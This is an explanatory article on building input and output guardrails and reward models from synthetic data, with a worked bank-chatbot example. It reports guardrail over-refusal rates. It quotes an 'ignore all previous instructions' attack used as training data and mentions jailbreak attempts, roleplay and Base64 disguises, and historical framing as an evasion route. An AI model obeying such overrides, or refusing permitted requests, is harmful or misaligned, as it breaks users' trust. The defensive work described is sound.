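# Using synthetic data to build reward models and guardrails for deployed generative AI applications

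## Reward models, guardrails and the lack of data before launch

A generative AI application is a product built around a language model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about health policy. Developers often surround the main model with guardrails, which are separate components that check inputs or outputs and can block, replace or escalate them. Some developers also train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt and usually learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. Both guardrails and reward models need examples, and the most useful ones would show what the application's users type and what the model replies. These do not exist before launch, so teams turn to synthetic data, meaning examples, labels or both that come from a model or program rather than from users or human annotators.

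Synthetic examples are quick to make, but the users a language model simulates may not resemble real users. A safeguard trained on data from simulated users can score very well when tested on more of the same data, even if it would work poorly for real users. The central question is what a team can know before launch about whether a safeguard is adequate.

### The path of a request

The health-policy chatbot is an example from *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), a paper from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The chatbot's developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its job. When a user sends a request, an input filter (a guardrail on user requests) checks it before the main model receives it. The paper's filter takes the system prompt and the user's prompt together and outputs a probability that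 the user's prompt is off-topic. A question about how to claim a subsidy should get a low probability and pass, while a request for a Python program should get a high one and be refused.

The main model now drafts an answer, and an output filter checks the draft. *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at IBM that would suit this chatbot. It flags any text that explicitly recommends a course of action for someone's health, whether the advice is good or bad. If the draft passes, the user sees it.

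GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for published official guidance, has roughly this layout. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that classifies the question, a search step that retrieves relevant pages and a main model that answers from them, with one guardrail before generation and another after it. Each guardrail is a further call to a large language model (LLM) with the rules in the prompt, rather than a specially trained classifier, according to the developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The input check returns pass or fail. The output check returns "false", or "true" with the numbers of the rules that the draft broke. The decision record *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the team added the output check in 2024 after red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) exposed problems that the developers did not believe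 they could fix by rewording the main prompt. Other applications use a trained classifier or fixed rules to check the output text, and *Beyond Training* (2026) counts all of these as versions of one runtime layer between model and user.

A failed check does not have to end in a refusal. In *PLLuM* (2025), a project on Polish language models, when an output fails, the system internally requests a repaired answer. The guardrail checks the new version before the user gets it, and developers can choose to return a fixed text instead. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the filter immediately blocks prompts with high harmfulness scores. Prompts with middling scores go to the main model, and the filter then checks the response. On the safe half of XSTest, a set of permitted prompts whose wording looks dangerous, the filter blocked 24 prompts and the main model refused only three more by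 itself, so the guardrail caused most of the unnecessary refusals.

### What a reward model does differently

A reward model outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe two main uses for it. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers adjust the main model so that its responses earn higher scores. This use is confined to training, so the reward model takes no part in handling user requests. The other is best-of-N sampling, where the application samples several candidate replies, scores each with the reward model and returns the top one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls this "generate-then-rank". In this use, the reward model runs during each request, between the main model and the output filter.

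A reward model's score is graded and, more importantly, relative. Training pushes the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one, so only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding ten to every score for that prompt would not change any comparison. If the chatbot drafts four replies to a question about a painkiller and all four give personal medical advice, best-of-four selection will still return the least bad one, while an output filter can reject them all. But the filter can't help choose between two permitted replies when one is clear and the other is useless.

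A developer could turn a reward model into a guardrail by blocking every response that scores below a threshold. Pairwise training doesn't set that threshold, so the developer would have to find it using separate examples of permitted and forbidden responses.

### Counting a guardrail's errors

Many guardrails also start from a score. For example, a classifier might output a probability of 0.7 that a prompt breaks the rules, and the guardrail acts if the score is above a set threshold. The guardrail can let through a violating input or output (a miss, or false negative) or block a permitted one (a false refusal, or false positive).

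The counts below are invented, for a test of 1,000 prompts of which 100 are forbidden and 900 permitted.

| Threshold | Forbidden, blocked | Forbidden, let through (misses) | Permitted, blocked (false refusals) | Permitted, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 135 | 765 |

Recall is the share of forbidden prompts that the guardrail catches, which is 80 out of 100 (80%) at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were forbidden, which is 80 out of 125 (64%). The false-positive rate is the share of permitted prompts that the guardrail blocks, which is 45 out of 900 (5%). Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the number of false refusals, but they have different denominators, and precision also depends on how common violations are in the test.

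F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At the 0.5 threshold, F1 on violations is 0.71. F1 on permitted prompts is 0.96, because they are plentiful and mostly easy to classify. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.84. It treats both classes as equally important, so it can make a guardrail look better than its F1 on violations alone. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a guardrail that blocked nothing would be right on 90% of these prompts.

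Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 92% but triples the false-positive rate to 15%, and F1 falls to 0.56. A team that fears one piece of bad medical advice more than a hundred irritated users might well choose 0.3 despite the lower F1, because F1 doesn't account for that preference.

Chua and colleagues report that thresholds at their agency typically lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and that organisations often tune them using pilot tests or real user data. A team with neither must choose its threshold from scores on synthetic prompts, and a score of 0.5 may mean something different for real prompts.

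### The cold start

The cold start is the period before and just after launch, when no real usage data exist. The term appears in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Waiting for usage data is enough for some kinds of example, but violations stay scarce after launch. Among user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the second rate, annotators would have to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find a hundred examples. Cheng and colleagues found health advice in only eight of 5,000 samples of real production data. Those samples were one company's internal data from one period, so the exact rate will not carry over to a public health chatbot, but the order of magnitude is a concern for anyone who plans to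 collect a training set by waiting.

Companies that already have the data rarely share them. Cheng and colleagues point out that only a few corporations hold large logs of prompts and responses, that these logs are proprietary, and that privacy concerns worsen the shortage in healthcare and finance. OpenAI could not release its test set of production traffic, for privacy and legal reasons.

Labelling also costs money, and *Fence* (2026), on small guardrail models, argues that human annotators often can't feasibly label as much data as such models need. Paid annotators don't always label consistently, either. Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions because annotators and auditors disagreed about borderline cases. They also trained models on one half of the data to flag suspect labels in the other, and had every flagged item relabelled if more than 30% of an audited portion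 was wrong.

Public datasets help a little at the start, but models trained on them did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic. The production prompts were much longer than the public examples, which often came from Wikipedia and Twitter. One version gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Cheng and colleagues stress that output filters have an additional mismatch, because people wrote or curated most public datasets, while the filters check machine-written text.

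A pilot with a limited group of users partly eases these problems. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) counts 508 attempts across two pilots to jailbreak the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reports that the guardrails prevented all of them. That count can include only attempts that a person or system recognised. A pilot also exposes users to the system, so the team needs some safeguards before it starts.

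### Text, labels and test sets

"Synthetic data" covers three different jobs, and it matters which of them a team has handed to a model.

An LLM can write the text while people keep control of the labels. Cheng and colleagues took existing passages, asked an LLM what question each one might answer, then asked it that question and kept the new reply. This produced text in the style that an output filter will encounter. Because the old labels might no longer fit, the team grouped the new texts by similarity, had a person label only the text at the centre of each group, and copied that label to the rest of the group. In manual spot checks, between 87.5% and 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the source dataset.

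The model can also supply the label along with the text. Chua and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write on-topic and off-topic user prompts for a given system prompt, and generated more than two million pairs. Each label is whatever the instruction requested, so it is wrong whenever the model fails to do as asked. These failures will tend to cluster in cases close to the line between permitted and forbidden. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, treat all such initial labels as weak and clean the data before relying on them. OpenAI's team generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set held, took the labels from the instructions, and found that adding all of the examples made the classifier worse. They suspected that the noise hurt because they already had a large, good dataset, so a team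 with no data might fare differently.

The third use of synthetic data is as a test set. Chua and colleagues tested their classifiers on 17,201 held-out synthetic examples, and the better one reached an F1 of 0.99. It did nearly as well on examples from other companies' models, which is decent evidence that it had not merely learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's output. On JailbreakBench, an external benchmark, the same classifier's F1 was 0.72. The two scores aren't directly comparable because JailbreakBench, which contains jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts that the researchers paired with random system prompts, tests a different task from spotting off-topic questions. Still, nobody could have predicted the JailbreakBench score from the score on synthetic data.

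The synthetic-to-real gap is the difference between how well a reward model or guardrail performs on synthetic test data and how well it performs on real inputs. Poor synthetic text or labels in the training set make the model worse, and a good test can reveal the problem. But if the same generator wrote the training and test sets, both will lack the kinds of request it doesn't produce, and the test score will stay high even if the model fails on them.

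### History: two papers from 2022

Machine-made preferences became prominent with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human judgements. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues replaced these with a model's judgements under a written policy, which stated in natural language what a system should allow and forbid. They called this policy a constitution. They showed the model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and asked which response was less harmful. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model. Crowdworkers then rated the resulting assistant as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback alone.

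The OpenAI moderation paper, from the same year, used generated text for categories too rare to collect. The team wrote prompt templates for GPT-3 with slots to fill at random. One template for self-harm specified the narrator, the date of the act, the type of text (an online forum post), the writing level and a word that had to appear, such as "camera". It also banned the phrase "self-harm". The team labelled the generated text and used it to build the first classifier and train annotators.

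A later comparison in the paper gives some idea of how much synthetic examples helped. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On production traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to only 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. For hateful content, the three scores were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843. This is not a fair comparison of synthetic and real data, because the team had curated the synthetic examples to reduce bias and patch known weaknesses, not to stand in for ordinary traffic.

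Since then, some developers have begun training on generated examples alone instead of adding them to a curated dataset. *BARRED* (2026) does this, starting from a policy definition and a few unlabelled examples. Others skip the training set and give the policy directly to a model built to label content under it, such as those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach to developers with too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk.

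## How a written policy becomes labelled examples for a guardrail

A team that wants to train a filter on generated examples has to write its policy first. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), from the guardrail vendor DynamoAI, uses a short template with a name, a description, allowed behaviours, disallowed behaviours and, optionally, a few sample prompts. The list of allowed behaviours is easy to neglect, but without it the labels follow the generator's default boundary between allowed and disallowed behaviour.

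Suppose a bank is about to launch a chatbot that can explain the bank's products but must not give investment advice, and it wants an input filter to block requests for advice. The first draft of the filter's policy forbids asking whether to buy, sell, hold or switch an investment. It permits asking what a product is, how it works, what it costs and what its risks are. (This policy is invented and may not match what a regulator would count as advice.) The bank's compliance staff test the draft on five requests.

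| Request | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I've got £20,000 in savings. Should I move it into your Global Equity Fund?" | Forbidden | Asks for a decision about the customer's own money |
| "Markets are falling. Do I sell the bond fund now or wait?" | Forbidden | Asks when to sell |
| "I've got £20,000 in savings. What would you charge me to move it into your Global Equity Fund?" | Permitted | Asks for a published fee |
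| "Markets are falling. If I sell the bond fund now, how long do I wait for the money?" | Permitted | Asks about a procedure |
| "I retire in two years. Is the Global Equity Fund meant for someone like me?" | Unclear | The draft supports either label |

The two permitted requests are near-miss examples, meaning they resemble forbidden ones in topic and wording. The draft doesn't settle how to label the last request. The fund's factsheet recommends the fund for people who can leave their money alone for at least five years, so a truthful answer is both a product fact and, in effect, advice not to buy.

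Either decision would be reasonable, but the bank has to choose one, or the generator will produce similar requests as both permitted and prohibited examples. Suppose it adds a clause saying that customers may ask whom a product is for, and that the chatbot may quote the published holding period but may not apply it to the customer's circumstances. The retiree's request is now permitted, and the part of the clause about what the chatbot may say belongs in the output filter's policy.

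This edit takes a minute before generation but requires relabelling examples afterwards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware on an open-weight input filter, describes a policy that the developers fixed before generating any data. The policy lists 29 harmful areas and, for each one, the legitimate uses that the filter must let through. Some entries would suit the bank. "Regulated professional advice" is a harmful area, and general financial information is permitted. Neither entry settles the retiree's question, which is why a bank can't simply borrow somebody else's policy.

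### Narrow categories

If the bank asks a language model for a thousand requests for investment advice, most of them will probably be versions of "Should I buy this fund?" The bank can get more variety by generating examples for narrower categories, such as choosing between funds, dividing savings among them, timing a sale, moving a pension and predicting returns.

Astroware's taxonomy has 46 policy areas (17 of them entirely harmless), 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists legitimate uses and the words it shares with them. For the use of accelerants in arson, the shared words include "pour pattern" and the legitimate uses include reading a fire investigation report. The developers then combine each subcategory with different forms of request. The accelerant subcategory has three kinds of interaction (direct, roleplay or hypothetical), three levels of detail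 and three formats, which makes 27 combinations to fill with examples.

In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail from Ant Group for AI agents, which act through tools such as file readers and web requests. They divide the risks into 185 variants, 160 for requests and 25 for responses. They gave each variant's definition to 74 open-weight language models, so the first round for requests alone needed up to 11,840 generation prompts. They used so many models because each tends to phrase text differently.

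The drawbacks of finer categories are that each gets fewer examples and two neighbouring ones can contradict each other. Astroware's policy has to cover everything from nerve agents to defamation, while the bank has one prohibition and could probably manage with a couple of dozen categories.

### The label comes before the text

Chua and colleagues and OpenAI's team both chose the label first, then asked a model to write text that fit it. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method more strictly. Its system routes court communications to units of a legal office, so it isn't a guardrail, but its way of making data would carry over to one. Code first samples a structured specification that includes the destination unit, the type of legal act, the deadline and whether the court has granted an injunction. The code then computes every label from that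 specification using fixed rules, and only afterwards assembles a text to match.

For the bank, a specification might be:

- category: timing a sale
- product: bond fund
- mentions the customer's circumstances: yes
- asks for: a decision
- tone: worried

The rule forbids requests for a decision about the customer's own investments. If the code changes only "a decision" to "a procedure", the label becomes permitted, which creates a near-miss pair like the ones in the table. Policy changes also take less work this way. After the retiree's question, the bank adds "intended buyer" as a value for "asks for" and writes a rule for it. Nobody has to reread the existing examples, provided the specifications already separate the cases that the new rule treats differently.

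The text may still fail to match its specification. Antunes and colleagues check for this by training a classifier on some of their text templates and testing it on the others. If the classifier mistakes a template for a different type of legal act, they rewrite the template. They drafted this material with a language model's help, and no legal expert had reviewed it when they published.

### Near-miss pairs

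Most of *HaloGuard 1.0*'s defence against false refusals comes from near-miss pairs. For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a permitted counterpart that keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but replaces the misuse with a legitimate purpose. They used nine kinds of purpose, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. Their software stops with an error if a counterpart is missing. The generator then writes each harmful prompt and its matching permitted prompt in a single call, so that both have the same style. The source pool contains 155,769 of these permitted prompts.

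Ant Group's generators also write examples in pairs, an attack and a harmless request with similar wording. In one pair from *SingGuard-NSFA*, the attack orders the system to ignore all previous instructions, while the harmless request asks it to ignore the user's last question because they want to change the subject. A filter that reacts to the words "ignore" and "previous" can't classify both correctly.

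A fixed list of legitimate purposes carries some risk. If permitted prompts about weapons are always historical or journalistic, the filter might learn that historical framing is safe, and an attacker could use that framing. Astroware's generation prompt therefore rejects harmful requests that use fiction or history to look permitted. The bank has a smaller version of this problem. Its permitted requests are mostly "what" or "how" questions, so it also needs forbidden requests without the obvious "should I", such as "My brother-in-law put everything into your equity fund. Smart?"

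Most of the bank's customers ask about things like a new card or the opening hours, so near misses alone would not represent them. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore also includes ordinary harmless prompts. Of its 1,259,451 examples, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are permitted but close to a boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary. The developers argue that boundary examples and ordinary examples prevent different kinds of false refusal, and that a filter trained mostly on harmful material becomes prone to flagging anything unfamiliar.

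### Style, language and shortcuts

A classifier will use any feature that separates the labels, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the generator writes the bank's forbidden requests as anxious paragraphs and its permitted ones as single questions. The filter can then separate them by length, and it may block a customer who writes a long message about a lost card.

Astroware ran into this problem with languages. An early version of its data contained translations of harmful prompts only, and the resulting filter flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated both the harmful and the safe prompt in each pair, into 46 languages, but this only partly helped. In the multilingual evaluation, the smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models still blocked 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian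 ones, against 22.1% in English. The developers attributed this to these languages having among the smallest shares of harmful examples, partly because translation models had refused to translate so many of them.

Astroware has the generator imitate the style of existing prompts. Many of these come from public datasets such as ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, so the training data are only partly synthetic. The developers also found that language models tend to write longer prompts than requested, so they asked for shorter ones. When they disguise a harmful prompt with a roleplay frame or an encoding such as Base64, they apply the same disguises to permitted prompts so that the disguise alone doesn't predict the label. A bank with no chatbot logs could use its customer emails, call transcripts and website searches as style examples, if its privacy rules allow that. An output filter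 needs text that reads like a chatbot's reply, and backprompting is one way to produce it.

Antunes and colleagues propose a direct test of whether these precautions worked. They train a crude classifier that sees only surface features, such as length, metadata or the presence of a certain phrase, and check whether it can predict the label. They then shuffle the labels repeatedly and measure the classifier's accuracy each time, which gives a permutation null, the range of accuracies that chance alone would produce. For example, length alone might predict the right label for 71% of 1,000 bank requests, half of them forbidden, while shuffled labels give between 47% and 53%. Length is then a shortcut, and the bank should regenerate either the forbidden or the allowed requests.

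The design includes planted shortcuts to confirm that the test can find them. It also allows for features that are legitimately related to the label. For example, "Should I" suggests a request for advice, but "Should I bring my passport to open an account?" is harmless. For a feature like this, the test uses only examples that share it, and checks that the full text can separate the labels while metadata alone can't. Antunes and colleagues don't report results from these tests, so it's unclear how often they catch something that careful generation missed.

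### Wrong labels and refusals

To catch wrong labels in *SingGuard-NSFA*, Ant Group has a second model label every example, then discards those where its label differs from the generator's. The team repeats this check after translation, and a larger model then relabels everything that remains. O'Neill and colleagues ask the generator to reconsider its own labels, which seems weaker, since a model that has misread a policy once may misread it again. Other pipelines have several models debate the label.

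Two models can agree on a wrong label if they share a misunderstanding. Models also tend to disagree about borderline requests, so discarding disagreements probably removes many of the examples the bank needs most, such as the retiree's question. It would make sense for compliance staff to read a sample of the discarded examples, both to recover useful ones and to find other places where the policy is unclear. Astroware keeps its rejected and rewritten examples for this sort of diagnosis. When examples meant to be permitted in one policy area repeatedly contain forbidden content, the developers suspect a problem with the policy or the generation prompt.

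Checks can also wrongly reject most of the examples they screen. In a small trial with Amharic, Astroware's checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review found to be accurate. The developers switched that check off for several African languages.

A model asked to write or translate a harmful prompt may refuse, and a pipeline that doesn't check for refusals can store "I can't help with that" as an example with the wrong label. Astroware first noticed this when a search for English refusal phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, which was then labelled harmless. The *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline now converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with 16 standard refusals, and drops anything with a similarity above 0.72. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real prompts between 0.40 and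 0.61, so the threshold falls well between the two ranges.

Few models would refuse to write a customer's request for investment advice, so this problem should have little effect on the bank's input filter. It might affect the output filter, because a model asked to write a reply that gives advice may well add that it is not a financial adviser. If most forbidden replies carry that disclaimer, the filter may learn to block the disclaimer.

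### Duplicates and test data

Language models repeat themselves, and extra copies of a request teach a classifier little. Ant Group removes near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that cuts texts into short overlapping pieces and quickly estimates what share of the pieces two texts have in common. "Should I put £20,000 in the bond fund?" and "Should I put £30,000 in the bond fund?" would count as near-duplicates, but so might the risky and benign members of a near-miss pair. To keep such pairs, *SingGuard-NSFA* compares risky examples only with risky ones and benign examples only with benign ones. In its second round of generation, it keeps only about 1,000 examples per risk variant, balanced across the generators so that no single model's style dominates.

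Some models also got stuck repeating words or phrases within a single text when translating into rarer languages. This affected over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. Astroware drops a translation if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or if any two-word sequence appears four or more times.

Pairs complicate the split between training and test data. If the bank trains on "Should I move it into your Global Equity Fund?" and tests on the twin about charges, the filter's training data already contains the sum, the fund and most of the sentence. Astroware therefore keeps a prompt, its twin, and every disguised version and translation on the same side of the split. Antunes and colleagues divide their phrases, templates and fictitious organisations into four sets before generation, with no items or paraphrases shared between sets. Ant Group wrote new generation prompts and risk descriptions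 for its test set and removed test examples that nearly matched training ones.

The test is still not independent of the team that wrote it. At Ant Group, seven models vote on the test labels, and two of them are the models that checked the training labels.

### Training the classifier

The bank now has a file of requests with labels, and the rest is standard machine learning. The classifier reads a request and outputs $p$, its probability that the request is forbidden. Let $y$ be 1 if the label is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The cross-entropy loss for that request is

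$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

When a request is forbidden, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Training goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the classifier's weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss.

The formula also makes it clear why near-miss pairs work. Take the two requests about moving £20,000. If the classifier relies only on the words they share, it has to give both the same $p$, and the total loss for the pair is

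$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

The combined loss on the two examples is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 1.39. To do better, the classifier has to use the words that differ between them, which show whether the customer wants advice. Without the permitted example, the classifier could bring the loss close to zero by flagging every mention of £20,000.

The classifier can be quite small. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned language models of about a gigabyte, with at most 5,000 examples for a single policy. *SingGuard-NSFA* first trains a larger model to write out its reasoning about each risk, then freezes it and adds a tiny network for each of seven risk domains, with one hidden layer of 64 units. Cross-entropy training changes only these small networks, so adding a domain doesn't affect the existing ones. A check with the small networks takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds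 for the written reasoning, and the F1 scores are nearly the same. Astroware trains its model to generate the label as text, with the loss summed over the label's tokens (word pieces). Training the smaller model took eight hours on two high-end graphics processors.

The bank still needs a threshold. Astroware sets a separate one for each label on held-out data, so it can be stricter about some harms than others. But thresholds set on synthetic data may not carry over to other data. Antunes and colleagues used synthetic examples to fit a correction to their model's confidence. The correction helped on other synthetic examples of the main question type, but on a public dataset it nearly doubled the loss, from 0.123 to 0.232.

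### How well the finished filters did

The four *SingGuard-NSFA* models reached F1 scores between 94.88 and 96.95 in reasoning mode on Ant Group's own test of requests. On 3,435 prompts that the team adapted from five outside benchmarks, they scored between 88.55 and 91.29. The best competing guardrail scored about 85 on both. The largest model's F1 fell by six points because its precision dropped from 95.32% to 85.76%, while its recall hardly changed. Based on the published counts, the share of benign prompts that it flagged rose from about 4% to about 33%. Those benign prompts came from attack benchmarks, so the model would probably flag fewer harmless requests from ordinary customers. Even so, a team that saw only the first test would have badly underestimated false refusals. The developers warn that their tests may overstate the model's performance.

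The experiments also suggest that a small team could stop after the first round of generation. The second round, which used examples from the first as seeds, nearly doubled the training data for requests but raised F1 on the researchers' own request test by less than half a point.

The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model averaged an F1 of 90.9 over seven public benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best competitor, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The larger model averaged about 92, but the report gives its false-positive rate as both 3.5% and 4.7%, and its miss rate as both 9.6% and 7.7%. The gains over competitors were largest on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Astroware had used the training portions of both datasets as style models, so these gains are weaker evidence for a team that has no similar data to imitate.

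Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its filter's apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Correcting those labels cuts the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the cases are convincing (one benchmark counts "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful). But Astroware judged the labels against its own policy and reviewed only cases where the filter and the benchmark disagreed. It would have missed any wrong label that the filter matched, so the corrected miss rate is probably too low.

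The results in *Narrow Decision Models* show less about its data. After training on public and synthetic data, the model sent 37.6% of synthetic communications to the right unit in organisation charts not used in training, compared with 15.2% for keyword search. A later version, trained further on real legal documents, agreed with an existing language-model classifier on 91.2% of held-out documents. A simple word-frequency baseline agreed with the classifier on 90.2%, and neither figure measures agreement with people.

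The closest thing to a test of the bank's filter is a benchmark that O'Neill and colleagues built for a policy against financial advice. A compliance officer and annotators who knew the policy labelled the benchmark by hand. A small classifier trained on synthetic examples for that policy scored an F1 of 86.15, while GPT-4o scored 80.07. Pretraining on a million synthetic examples from 251,000 other policies, and then merging several models, raised the classifier's score to 91.49. This is encouraging for the bank, but DynamoAI wrote the benchmark, and GPT-4o is now an old model to compare against.

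On public benchmarks, a simple type of classifier scored slightly lower on average when trained on synthetic data than when trained on existing real data (81.99 against 84.23). Most of that difference came from OpenAI's moderation test set, where the scores were 70.22 and 86.73.

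## How synthetic comparisons train a reward model

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs, unlike the bank's input filter, which learns from single requests. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot, "What happens if I leave the Global Equity Fund after a year?" Reply A gives the published exit fee and explains that the holding may have lost value. Reply B gives the same fee but tells the customer to stay invested until markets recover. Reply A should be labeled as better because the bank forbids advice.

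### One pair in numbers

Reward models commonly learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that can also turn match results into ratings for sports teams. It makes the probability that A wins depend on the difference between two scores, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and equal scores give 0.5. When the label names A as the winner, the loss is

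$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

This is the input filter's cross-entropy loss again, applied to a difference between scores.

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31 for $r(A)$ and +0.31 for $r(B)$. Training moves against the gradient, so A's score rises and B's falls.

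If an LLM judge instead finds B more reassuring and labels it the winner, the loss becomes 1.17 and the gradients become +0.69 and −0.69. The wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction more than twice as hard as the correct label pushed them in the right one. This imbalance grows as the reward model improves. Once A leads by 3 points, a correct label produces gradients of magnitude 0.05, while a wrong label produces gradients of magnitude 0.95.

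Random errors are still fairly harmless. If 10% of the labels on pairs like this one are wrong, training settles where the model gives A a 0.9 chance of being preferred, a lead of about 2.2 points, so A still ranks above B. But if the judge consistently favours reassurance, most labels on such pairs will be wrong, and the reward model will learn to rank B first even if we collect more labels from the same judge.

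Errors are also more common when two replies are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses an annotator whose accuracy rises with the gap in quality between the replies. In one setting, where both replies are sampled from the same model, only about 67% of the labels are correct. Making the quality of the replies ten times more variable raises this to 84%. A team that samples both replies from one chatbot at default settings may therefore be collecting many labels that are barely better than chance.

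### Four ways to make the pairs

The bank could sample two replies from its chatbot and ask an LLM judge which one better follows the written policy, as Bai and colleagues did with their constitution. This works for almost any prompt and needs no reference answers. But every label reflects the judge's preferences, so it matters a great deal that the judge agrees with people.

The second method is to take a good reply and deliberately make it worse. The bank could have a model insert a recommendation into reply A, so the label is known before the model writes the text. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used roughly 3,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, to make pairs of a practitioner-approved answer and a version edited to be worse. They used the pairs to test LLM judges, not to train a reward model, but pairs made this way would suit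 either purpose.

The edit could introduce a shortcut like those in the input filter's data. For example, if the recommendation is always added as a final sentence, the worse reply will be longer, and the reward model could learn to penalize length instead of the recommendation. The bank could vary where the recommendation appears. It could also have the model that made the edit rewrite reply A without changing its meaning, so that both replies have the same style.

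Some prompts have answers that a program can check, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses them to build training data. Two small models answered questions several times each, mostly in mathematics and other subjects with verifiable answers, and a program marked the answers. Whenever a question had at least one right and one wrong answer, one of each formed a preference pair. These make up the largest part of a dataset of about 420,000 pairs.

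| Source | Pairs | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | Existing preference dataset |
| Tülu 3 | 80,000 | Existing preference dataset |
| New replies to Tülu 3 prompts | 80,000 | GPT-4o as judge |
| Questions with checkable answers | 180,000 | A program that marks answers |

The checkable pairs played a smaller role in training than the table suggests. They make up 43% of the dataset but only an eighth of the examples drawn to train the 32-billion-parameter model, because the developers sampled the four sources in the ratio 5:1:1:1. The stated mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model does not include them.

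The resulting model reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner, instead of scoring each response separately as a Bradley-Terry model does. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the labelled winner and −1 otherwise. The developers also trained models on the same data to name a winner without reasoning. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the reasoning version of the 7B model scored higher on reasoning questions (90.0% against 79.5%) but lower on safety (80.7% against 85.5%). At 32B, the two versions scored about the same on safety. Written reasoning therefore seems to help most on questions that require working something out, and it isn't an obvious improvement for a bank that mainly wants to penalise responses that give advice.

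A program can check some of the bank's material, such as whether the exit fee in a reply matches the factsheet, but it can't easily check whether "many customers choose to stay invested" amounts to a recommendation.

### Making pairs without text

The fourth method generates embeddings instead of written responses. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start with 1,000 human preference pairs and convert each response into an embedding. They then train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding to a few numbers (16 in practice) and learns to rebuild it. Adding a little random noise to the compressed version before rebuilding it produces a new embedding close to the original. The new embedding keeps the original's label, so a variation on a preferred response also counts as preferred. They then train another small network to score embeddings, using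 both the original and synthetic pairs.

Tao and colleagues tested each scorer by having it pick the best of 16 replies and grading the choice with a separate, well-trained reward model. Training on the 1,000 original pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness gave an average grade of 1.43. Expanding the data eightfold in embedding space raised it to 2.20, while the best method that generated text reached 1.93. The embedding method took 0.4 hours in total, compared with 5.2 for the text method, and its generator had half a million parameters rather than 8 billion.

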